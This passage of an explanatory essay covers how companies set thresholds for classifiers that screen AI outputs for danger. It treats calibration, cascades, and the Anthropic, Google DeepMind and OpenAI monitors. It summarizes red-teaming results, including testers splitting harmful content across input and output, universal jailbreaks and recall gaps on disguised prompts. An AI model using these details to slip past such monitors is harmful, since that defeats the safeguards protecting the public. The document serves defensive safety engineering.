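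A cap on alerts can also discard correct ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors, replayed one set of records with a cap of ten alerts. Earlier alerts filled the queue and crowded out both alerts about a real attack, even though four of the five voting detectors had agreed on them. This was a single episode, and in another test a cap of ten kept both attack campaigns while a cap of five lost both. One precaution is to let a new high-scoring alert replace a lower-scoring one that nobody has opened yet.

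Another drawback of flagging a fixed share of traffic every hour is that dangerous outputs don't arrive at a steady rate. In the payment-fraud simulations of *PixSim* (2026), flagging the top share of each hour's scores worked worse on average than using a probability cut-off, as long as the classifier was good. The gap was larger when analysts had half their normal capacity. The fixed share did better only when scores were bunched so tightly at the extreme that a probability cut-off no longer worked.

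Several limits may apply at once. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), on defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, describes choosing either the safest threshold that fits the time available or the cheapest one that meets a safety target, depending on which limit binds. The cost rule remains useful even when it doesn't set the threshold, because it can show that the budget is too small. In the running example, the average flagged exchange has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is about $45,000, while a review costs $5. A company that believes those figures should hire more reviewers before debating the threshold.

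### Calibrating on harmless traffic

To hold the false positive rate at 0.1%, a company can score a pool of 10,000 harmless exchanges and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Harmless examples are easy to find because dangerous exchanges are so rare that ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless. Removing everything that looks suspicious from the pool would set the threshold too low, because the harmless exchanges that look suspicious are the ones that determine it.

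The threshold depends on only about ten exchanges, and another sample of 10,000 would have a different top ten. If the exchanges are independent draws from the traffic, the true share of harmless traffic above the r-th highest of m scores follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, a result that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies to agent monitors. With r = 10 and m = 10,000, the true false positive rate has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 0.05% and 0.17%, or 5,000 to 17,000 false flags a day in the running example. A pool of a million would narrow the range to between 0.094% and 0.106%. If many exchanges come from the same few users, they aren't independent, so the estimate would be less precise than the size of the pool suggests.

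A threshold that just meets the limit on the pool will break it on new traffic about half the time. Tong and colleagues showed this by simulating 1,000 data sets with a 5% limit, and cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data and averages the results, did no better. Their remedy is to allow fewer flags in the pool. If f of n harmless examples score above the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit α is at most

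Σ (from i = 0 to f) C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.1%, this comes to about 3% with four flags and 7% with five. A company that wants 95% confidence can therefore allow only four flags instead of ten, and will lose some recall as a result.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, also offer a weaker guarantee that keeps the rate within the limit on average over possible calibration pools. It would allow nine flags. They recommend the stricter guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough examples to calibrate it.

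Certification makes a large difference in practice. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested several ways of setting thresholds on safety data sets. Thresholds that met a risk limit on the calibration data exceeded it on new data 51.7% of the time, compared with 7.8% for certified thresholds. However, the certified method often produced no threshold at all. With a 5% limit, it approved only 21.3% of the candidate policies.

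The procedure can't set a threshold when it has too few harmless examples. To certify any threshold with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 independent harmless examples for a 5% limit on the false positive rate, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. One of the tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Someone reading only the results might have mistaken the lack of alarms for a perfect false positive rate.

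Coarse scores can have the same effect. In one set of tests in *PrefixGuard* (2026), which covers failure warnings for agents, 25 of 48 trials produced no alerts. Successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the 10% limit.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The Neyman–Pearson and budget rules need only a score that ranks items well, but the cost rule needs a probability. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of danger only if the score is calibrated, so that 90% of the items with that score are dangerous, and scores usually aren't. Calibrating a score in this sense is different from calibrating a threshold on harmless traffic. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and widely used kind, tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

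A classifier can also be well calibrated for the wrong base rate. Companies often train on data with far more dangerous items than real traffic contains. If the dangerous and harmless items are otherwise of the same kinds as in deployment, the correction is

odds in deployment = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in deployment / base-rate odds in training)

If a classifier is trained on data that is half dangerous, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an exchange in that data is dangerous. When only one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, the same score means odds of about 1 to 1,010, or a probability of 0.1%. The score would have to be 0.99999 for an even chance of danger.

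Thresholds chosen by taking scores at face value can exceed the risk limit or be needlessly strict. In the tests in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, such thresholds exceeded the limit 42% of the time, in the worst case by 73 percentage points. On one data set where they were too strict, the classifier achieved 68.7% on the study's measure of usefulness, compared with 96.8% with a certified threshold that still kept within the risk limit.

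### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration pool. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second pool, built with the same filters from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

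Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, because a threshold based on 100 examples should give a true rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The two pools contained different messages. For example, 46% of the WildChat pool was in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS pool. Both collections consist of ordinary chatbot use, so a company that launches a coding tool or enters a new country might see a bigger change.

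*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a similar failure in an agent benchmark. Thresholds certified to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test tasks. According to the study, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution.

A small group of specialists can also raise the overall false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's first generation of separate classifiers, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. If questions like the harder ones made up 1% of the running example's traffic and were flagged at that rate, they would add about 26,000 false flags a day. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same robustness to attack, so part of the problem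 is the classifier's limited expertise. Until that improves, a separate threshold for verified specialists may be reasonable.

Both the model and its users can change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes left unchanged while developers update the model they read. In one case AUROC rose by only 0.003, but recall at a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate rose by 19 percentage points, a change that a team tracking only AUROC would have missed. Because the ranking was almost unchanged, the likeliest explanation is that scores rose overall, which would also have increased false positives.

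A company can easily notice a rising false positive rate by watching the share of items flagged each day, which requires no labelling. If the share moves from 0.1% to 0.3%, the traffic, the model or the classifier has changed. The company can't track recall this way. Raising the threshold until the number of flags returns to normal may hide a loss of recall, so the company should also test the new threshold on dangerous examples.

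### A middle band for human judgement

A screen can have two thresholds instead of one. The company lets items below the lower threshold through, blocks those above the upper threshold automatically, and sends those in between to a person. (With a second model in the person's place, this becomes a cascade.)

The upper threshold follows from the costs used earlier. Blocking without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $500, while a review costs $5, so automatic blocking is cheaper only when p exceeds 99%. At the running example's base rate, a flag would have to multiply the odds of danger by almost 10 million to justify automatic blocking, but this classifier's flag multiplies them by 900. If a reliable person were always available in time, the company would never block on this classifier's flag alone.

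In a live conversation, a person usually isn't available to review an answer in time, so the company also has to decide what happens while the answer waits. By the earlier calculation, the company should withhold the answer if the chance of danger is above about one in 10,000, and otherwise deliver it and review it afterwards. A short delay harms a user less than a refusal, which would justify withholding at a somewhat lower probability.

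Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, search for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within a review budget. When errors have unequal costs, human review is most valuable for items where letting the item through and blocking it have the same expected cost. If a miss costs $5 million, that point is at a probability far below 50%. Reviewing the items closest to 50%, where an automatic decision is most likely to be wrong, would maximize the number of correct decisions but would be a bad policy for rare catastrophes.

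In their simulations, the benefit of extra review shrank as the review budget grew. Using scores from a real system that matches duplicate records, they estimated near-maximal performance with people reviewing fewer than 3% of items. In the running example, 3% would be 300,000 reviews a day. The estimate also assumes calibrated probabilities and reviewers who never make mistakes, and the records had no verified labels to check it against.

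It seems more practical to set the two thresholds of a dangerous-output screen by different rules. A strict limit on false positives can determine the upper threshold, since wrongful blocks hurt users, and the review budget can determine the lower one.

### Can a catastrophe have a price?

Many people will object that no number can represent the harm from a pandemic or a collapsed power grid. They will say that any number would be arbitrary, and so would a threshold based on it.

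Elkan's framework can measure the harm of errors in any unit, because only the harm of a miss relative to that of a wasted review matters. A company could ask how many wasted reviews it would accept to prevent one miss. This makes the question more manageable but doesn't answer it, and for the gravest harms people may disagree about the answer by a factor of a thousand.

Sometimes that disagreement makes no difference. If a review costs $5 and a miss costs more than about $500,000, the cut-off falls below the running example's base rate. Someone who puts the cost of a miss at $5 million and someone who puts it at $5 billion would both want far more review than the company can provide.

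A company that never states the cost of missing a dangerous output still implies one through its review budget. If the least suspicious item that reviewers have time to check has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a review costs $5, the company is acting as if a miss costs about $5,000. Managers who think that figure is far too low have a reason to enlarge the budget.

The objection is much stronger for blocking. If a wrongful block costs $500 and a miss costs $5 million, the cut-off is a probability of one in 10,000. If a miss costs $5 billion, the cut-off falls to one in 10 million, which is below the base rate and would justify blocking nearly everything. The cost rule is unsuitable here because the cut-off depends almost entirely on the assumed cost of a miss, a figure nobody can defend.

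A fixed recall floor avoids using that number. The company decides, for example, that it must catch at least 95% of dangerous items in a category, sets the threshold to do so, and then finds the reviewers or the better classifier to handle the flags. Schirmer and colleagues' method can certify such a floor by capping missed detections instead of false alarms. It is best to fix the floor before seeing any results, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* did with its 80% requirement, so that nobody can lower it if the monitor performs poorly.

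Setting a minimum recall still requires a value judgement, since someone has to choose between 95% and 99%. It also requires dangerous examples, which are much scarcer than harmless ones. Certifying 95% recall with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent dangerous examples with no misses, and certifying 99% recall with the same confidence takes at least 299. This guarantee applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attacks may differ.

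If no threshold can meet the floor while staying within the false positive limit and the review budget, the company has to improve the classifier, pay for more review or restrict the capability.

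## Cheap first checks and costly second checks

To handle 10,000 flags a day, a company can hire reviewers, or it can run a second automated check on the flagged outputs and send people only what is left. The second approach is called a cascade. A cheap check runs on every output, and a more expensive one runs only on those the first check flags.

A first-stage flag only sends an output to the second check, so the company can set the first threshold low and accept many false positives. A miss at the first stage is final, because the output never reaches the second check. The first stage therefore needs high recall above all, and the second stage can supply most of the precision.

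### The arithmetic of two stages

In the running example, suppose a second check keeps 95% of the true flags it receives and 2% of the false ones.

| Exchanges per day | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

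Reviewers now receive about 286 exchanges a day instead of 10,090, and nearly one in three is dangerous. The second check has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, and the first classifier has a ratio of 900. Flags from both stages therefore multiply the odds that an exchange is dangerous by 42,750.

The price is a loss of recall:

overall recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall on what it receives

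Overall recall here is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The screen misses 14 or 15 dangerous exchanges a day, ten of them at the first stage. Even a perfect second check would not recover those ten, so overall recall would still be only 90%. A company that had committed to at least 95% recall would have to improve the first stage first. If it raised first-stage recall to 98%, the second check would still need to keep 97% of the dangerous exchanges it receives. Losses also accumulate across stages, so five stages that each keep 95% of the dangerous exchanges they receive together keep only 77%.

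The cascade does free some review capacity, which the company can use to improve recall. If reviewers can read 1,000 exchanges a day, the company could lower the first threshold until the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to about 0.45%. The second check would then receive 45,000 harmless exchanges and pass 900 of them on to reviewers. The lower threshold would probably flag some of the ten dangerous exchanges that the first check had missed.

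That calculation assumes the second check performs as well on the extra exchanges as on the original ones, which is doubtful. The extra harmless exchanges have lower first-stage scores, so they may be easier to clear. The extra dangerous ones scored below the higher threshold, so they may be better disguised.

A company can't reliably estimate a cascade's performance by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results. If the first stage catches mainly the obvious dangerous items, the second check will do better on them than on dangerous items in general. It will do worse on harmless items, because it receives only the ones that already look dangerous. A check that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic might well flag 2% of what a first stage sends it. It is safer to run the whole cascade on one set of labelled examples.

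### What a cascade costs to run

If the first check costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share s of all items, then

average cost per item = c₁ + s × c₂

The formula accounts for most of the compute savings in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on the second generation of Anthropic's classifiers. The company's first cascade used two language models, and the smaller needed about a third as much compute as the larger. The smaller model passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, so the cascade used 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. The smaller model used about 77% of that total, so the obvious way to save more was to find a first stage that needed less compute.

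Anthropic replaced the smaller model with a probe, which reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. As an illustration, the researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. If the first stage adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, total screening compute falls from 43% to 5.5% of what running the larger model on all traffic would take, which is almost exactly the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

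Only part of the earlier savings came from using two stages. The two-model cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, but an updated version of that classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first-generation system had one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the model's output. Testers got past it by disguising harmful content so that the input and output each looked harmless alone. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so the researchers turned to cascades.

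In the final version, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing (it smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it). If the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

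Each z is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of danger that a score implies, so zero means an even chance. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, or odds of about 2 to 1. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, whereas in a plain cascade the second check alone would determine the outcome.

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. At the running example's volume, the second check would receive 550,000 exchanges a day. That is too many to refuse, but a classifier can easily recheck them. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with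 23.7% for the first generation.

The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

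The vulnerabilities come from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 for a single attack strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such attack, but none that worked on all eight questions.

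The roughly 40-fold reduction in computing compared with the exchange classifier is well established. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single high-risk vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rules by then, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Most of those changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in the new system's favour.

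Even if a bounty programme finds no universal attack, one may still exist. Bounty participants found none on the two-model cascade, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the number of successful strategies per attempt, including all the failed attempts on the way to a working attack. It is not a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous outputs that get through. Once someone has a working strategy, they can reuse it, and the miss rate on their later requests could be close to 100%.

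The researchers also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound. The same can happen in any screen with several parts. A cascade has more connections that can fail, so someone needs to test the entire path from the first score to the block.

### Why the older system has two refusal rates

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from its 2025 paper on that system. The 0.073% listed above for the older design comes from a version the researchers built for the later comparison. They set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured its refusal rate on production traffic.

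The two figures therefore come from different builds, presumably measured on different traffic. Refusals fell by about a third relative to the rebuild. The final system still refuses slightly more often than either intermediate design, so its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

None of these numbers is a measured false positive rate. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

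In practice, the false positive rate is no higher than the refusal rate, and the two are close when dangerous queries are very rare. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, correct refusals make up at most 0.001 percentage points of the 0.05% refusal rate, so the false positive rate is at least 0.049%. If one query in 5,000 were dangerous and the system caught them all, the false positive rate would be 0.03%.

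In the running example, a low ceiling on the refusal rate would limit wrong refusals to about 5,000 exchanges a day. But the refusal rate doesn't measure precision. A system that refuses 0.05% of queries may be stopping mostly attackers or mostly chemistry teachers, and someone has to label a sample of the refused queries to find out which.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage can either clear an exchange or pass it on. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide on either side of the middle band described earlier, between the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Within that band, a Gemini language model takes the human reviewer's place.

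The upper threshold saves calls to the language model and protects true flags that the model might wrongly dismiss. In the running example, suppose 30 of the 90 true flags and 20 of the 10,000 false ones score above τ₂. The second check then handles 60 true flags and loses three, which leaves 87 in all instead of 85 or 86. False flags rise from about 200 to 220. Of the 50 exchanges that skip the second check, 60% are dangerous, well short of the 99% needed to justify blocking without human review at the costs assumed earlier, so these exchanges should go to reviewers.

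The Google DeepMind researchers tested their cascade on prompts about cyber misuse, using the weighted error rate described earlier, in which wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt counts most. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, and their chosen probe had 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash and trusting the probe on the rest gave a lower error than either alone.

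They also report lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. This probably refers to a different setting, because sending 8% of ordinary-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending every prompt.

Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse. At the extremes, the probe seems to have been right more often than the model checking it. Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better than those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. Designers shouldn't assume that the more expensive check is more accurate on every kind of item.

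The test results suggest that the combination worked because the probe and Flash did better on different kinds of harmful prompts. The probe missed 2.4% of harmful prompts altered with publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On harmful prompts that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

These findings are tentative. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The study also covered only what users typed, not the model's replies, and its long prompts posed a separate difficulty for probes. Still, it informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in its public Gemini products.

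### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The first tier of OpenAI's two-tier monitor checks whether content is about a given subject, and only the second, a reasoning model, checks whether it is dangerous. OpenAI described the original version, which covered only biology, in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives recall for the whole system in both biology and cybersecurity.

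| What OpenAI tested | Test examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, 2025 | Text resembling production traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, 2025 | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Whole system for biology, 2026 | Deliberately difficult cases | 94.8% | Not listed |
| Whole system for cybersecurity, 2026 | Deliberately difficult cases | 80.6% | Not listed |

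The share of dangerous biology that the system caught could be higher or lower than the 80% obtained by multiplying the two 2025 recall figures. The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on biology of all kinds, and disguised weapons requests may be harder to recognize as biology. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% comes from a test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary dangerous requests may be higher.

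The topic classifier's precision of 73.7% means that about three-quarters of the text it flagged was about biology, whether or not it was dangerous. OpenAI had set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted the loss of precision. The reasoning monitor's precision of 64.7% comes from a test in which dangerous examples were common. Its precision on real traffic would be much lower unless dangerous items were far more common among those the topic classifier passed on than in the traffic as a whole.

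A topic classifier can do that only to a limited extent. If 2% of the running example's traffic, including all the dangerous exchanges, were about biology, even a perfect topic classifier would pass on 200,000 exchanges a day and multiply the odds of danger by 50, compared with 900 for the example's first classifier. The reasoning monitor would have to do most of the sorting, and much of what it processed would be harmless homework.

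The subject of a request is easier to recognize than the intention behind it. A harmful request and a legitimate one may look almost the same, but detailed help with a pathogen nearly always looks like biology. A good topic classifier would miss only text that disguises its subject, and Anthropic's testers used disguises of roughly that kind.

For the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's activations. Content now goes to the reasoning monitor if any of these classifiers flags it. This is a sensible way to raise first-stage recall, because the first stage misses an item only if every classifier misses it, and the extra false positives only add work for the second stage. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the versions it released in August 2026.

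The newer table doesn't list precision, so readers can't tell how many legitimate users the whole system stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, its top model at the time, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models and can get in the way of harmless users. Those users can retry the prompt on a less capable model. A false positive therefore does less harm, and a company that can offer such a fallback can justify a stricter final threshold.

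Recall on a fixed set of examples also overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to block the attacks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

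### Averaging scores

A company can run both classifiers on every item and average their scores, instead of running them in sequence. An item that gets a low score from one classifier can then still cross the threshold if the other scores it high enough, so the first classifier no longer limits overall recall. However, the costly classifier has to run on every item.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the classifiers make the same errors. If each score has random error with variance σ², and the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the average has variance

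σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two classifiers' scores halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, which reduces the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 5%. If the errors are identical, the second classifier adds nothing.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports this pattern in about 7,000 red-team exchanges. Averaging the scores of two language-model classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, brought only modest gains. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the pair of language models, which takes more compute. The probe and the larger classifier also ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two language models did. This is plausible because the probe reads the protected model's activations, while both language models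 read the text.

The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used to measure it. For the probe and the larger classifier, though, equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weights can't have mattered much.

Anthropic's final system combines the two methods by averaging scores only for exchanges that the probe escalates, which gives most of the benefit for a small part of the compute. The probe's threshold still limits recall, because an exchange that scores below it never reaches the classifier. In offline tests, the researchers could match the larger classifier's robustness with a hundredth of its compute, which implies escalating about 1% of traffic. In production they escalate 5.5%, a reasonable precaution because real attackers may be better than the ones in the test set.

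### When both stages make the same errors

In a cascade, shared false positives do the most damage. Suppose the second check flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless traffic, just as the first does. What it does with the 10,000 false flags it receives depends on how far its errors overlap with the first classifier's:

| Share of false flags the second check repeats | False flags left per day | Precision |
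|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (errors unrelated) | 10 | 90% |
| 2% (running example) | 200 | 30% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 100% (errors identical) | 10,000 | 0.8% |

The second check has the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic in every row. A legitimate toxicology question may trigger both checks because it mentions a toxin. A second check that takes into account who is asking, or how much practical detail the answer contains, is more likely to clear the question than a larger classifier trained on the same examples as the first check.

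Shared misses improve a cascade's recall. A cascade flags an item only if both checks flag it, so two checks with 90% recall each catch 90% of dangerous items if they miss the same ones, but only 81% if their misses are unrelated. Shared misses do harm when the company relies on one check to catch what another missed, as when it averages scores or acts on a flag from either check.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 figures appear to show how large that harm can be. The monitor examines both the user's prompt and the model's reply. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on replies and 80.6% overall. OpenAI doesn't define the overall figure, but it is higher than the other two, which is consistent with counting an example as caught if the monitor flagged either the prompt or the reply.

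On that reading, the monitor missed 25.1% of the prompts and 20.2% of the replies. If those misses were unrelated, it would have missed both parts of about 5% of the examples, but it missed both in 19.4%. Checking the prompt as well as the reply added less than one percentage point of recall. In biology the overlap was smaller. The monitor missed both parts of 5.2% of the examples, compared with the 1.3% expected if the misses were unrelated. The same reasoning monitor judges both parts, so it isn't surprising that when it misses a cyber prompt, it usually misses the reply too.

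A second check can add little when it is too similar to the first, as a small study shows. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev to protect a small open language model. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement. They tried 970 prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful. In the simplest version, Jev blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or higher. In the staged version, it blocked prompts at 0.9 or higher and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, which Jev then scored.

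| Version | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0 |
| Staged, thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 79 |
| One threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0 |

The staged version refuses far fewer harmless prompts than the single threshold at 0.5. But raising the single threshold to 0.765 gives the same 4.0% refusal rate and lets through fewer harmful prompts, without reviewing any answers. When the researchers also tuned the staged version's thresholds, it did slightly better than the single threshold, with 3.9% of harmful prompts answered. That advantage disappeared when they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, and the best staged setting in that test used no review.

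Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, seven to harmful-labelled prompts and six to harmless ones. That is 19% of the harmful-labelled group and 14% of the harmless group, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 47.5 for the second check in the running example. The comparison slightly understates Jev's performance, because some of the harmful-labelled prompts had received harmless answers, which Jev was right to let through.

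The poor result has two likely causes. The same model made both judgements, so it probably got the same cases wrong both times. It also scored the answer without seeing the prompt, the weakness that had led Anthropic to replace its output classifier. The test used only one small target model and 970 prompts, three-quarters of them labelled harmful, so it can't settle how staged review would perform on real traffic. But every proposed cascade should have to beat a retuned single threshold, and that comparison takes almost no effort to run.

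## Warning signs that are escalated whatever the score

Even with a second check, the screen in the running example misses 14 or 15 of the 100 dangerous exchanges a day, because each of them scored too low at one stage or the other. A list of mandatory signs gives those exchanges another way to reach a reviewer. The combined rule is

escalate if (score ≥ threshold) OR (any mandatory sign is present)

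An exchange that contains a mandatory sign has to bypass every automated check that could dismiss it. If a later classifier can still dismiss the exchange, the sign is only an extra first-stage flag.

### What the combined rule adds

Let R be the recall of the screen without the list, and let m be the share of its misses that contain a mandatory sign. Then

combined recall = R + (1 − R) × m

If D is the number of dangerous items, H the number of harmless ones and q the share of harmless items that contain a sign, the list adds about

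D × (1 − R) × m + H × q

reviews. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the score will already have flagged a few of the harmless items.)

Suppose a sign appears in 40% of dangerous exchanges and in one of every 200,000 harmless ones. Escalating every exchange with the sign then adds 50 false reviews a day. The number of extra catches depends on m, the share of missed dangerous exchanges that show the sign, which may differ greatly from 40%. If the sign is independent of the score among dangerous exchanges, m is also 40%, so reviewers receive 5.8 more dangerous exchanges a day and recall rises from 85.5% to 91.3%. If the sign appears only in exchanges that already score high enough for review, the 50 false reviews bring no extra catches.

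| Share of the screen's misses that contain the sign | Extra catches per day | Overall recall | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (sign appears only where the score is high) | 0 | 85.5% | 336 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 87.0% | 337 |
| 40% (sign independent of the score) | 5.8 | 91.3% | 341 |
| 80% (sign more common where the score is low) | 11.6 | 97.1% | 347 |

The bottom row is possible because 40 dangerous exchanges a day contain the sign, and 12 of them could be among the misses. A designer should therefore look for signs in the kinds of exchange that the classifier scores badly. The most obvious signs of danger are often poor choices because the classifier has probably learned them already.

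A sign is easy to overrate when it is judged on its own. This sign has a likelihood ratio of 80,000, nearly twice the cascade's 42,750. Of the 90 exchanges that contain it each day, 40 are dangerous, a precision of 44%. But the score already catches most of those 40. Of the roughly 56 exchanges that the sign adds to the queue, about six are dangerous, or 10%.

Even so, the sign is a much better use of reviewers' time than a lower threshold. Lowering the first threshold until the false positive rate reached 0.45% would add 700 false reviews a day. If this caught all ten of the dangerous exchanges that the first classifier misses, which is unlikely, there would still be 70 false reviews for each catch, compared with about nine for the sign.

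The company also has to look for the sign in all traffic. If it searched only the exchanges that the first classifier had passed on, it could recover only the four or five a day that the second check wrongly dismisses. If 40% of those contained the sign, it would recover about two a day, and recall would reach only 87.3%. The search has to use little enough computation to run on 10 million exchanges, so signs that a simple program can look up are more practical than signs that a large model has to interpret.

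### The single-sign rule in hospitals

British hospitals have used a combined rule of this kind since 2012, and researchers have measured its drawbacks. Under the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, nurses give a patient up to three points for each of six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, and two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. In the original version, summarized in the Royal College of Physicians' *Outline clinical response to NEWS triggers* (2012), patients needed urgent assessment by a clinician if their total reached 5 or if they scored 3 on any single measurement.

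The Royal College of Physicians (2017) explains in its report on the updated score, NEWS2, that the designers worried staff might ignore one extreme reading, such as eight breaths a minute or fewer, if the patient's total was low. They expected such cases to be very unusual. The rule was a consensus among clinicians, and the score it modified was not designed to give a single 3 special meaning.

*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tested the rule on 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. The researchers counted how often each version would have triggered a call to a doctor, and how many deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care it would have flagged in the 24 hours before they happened.

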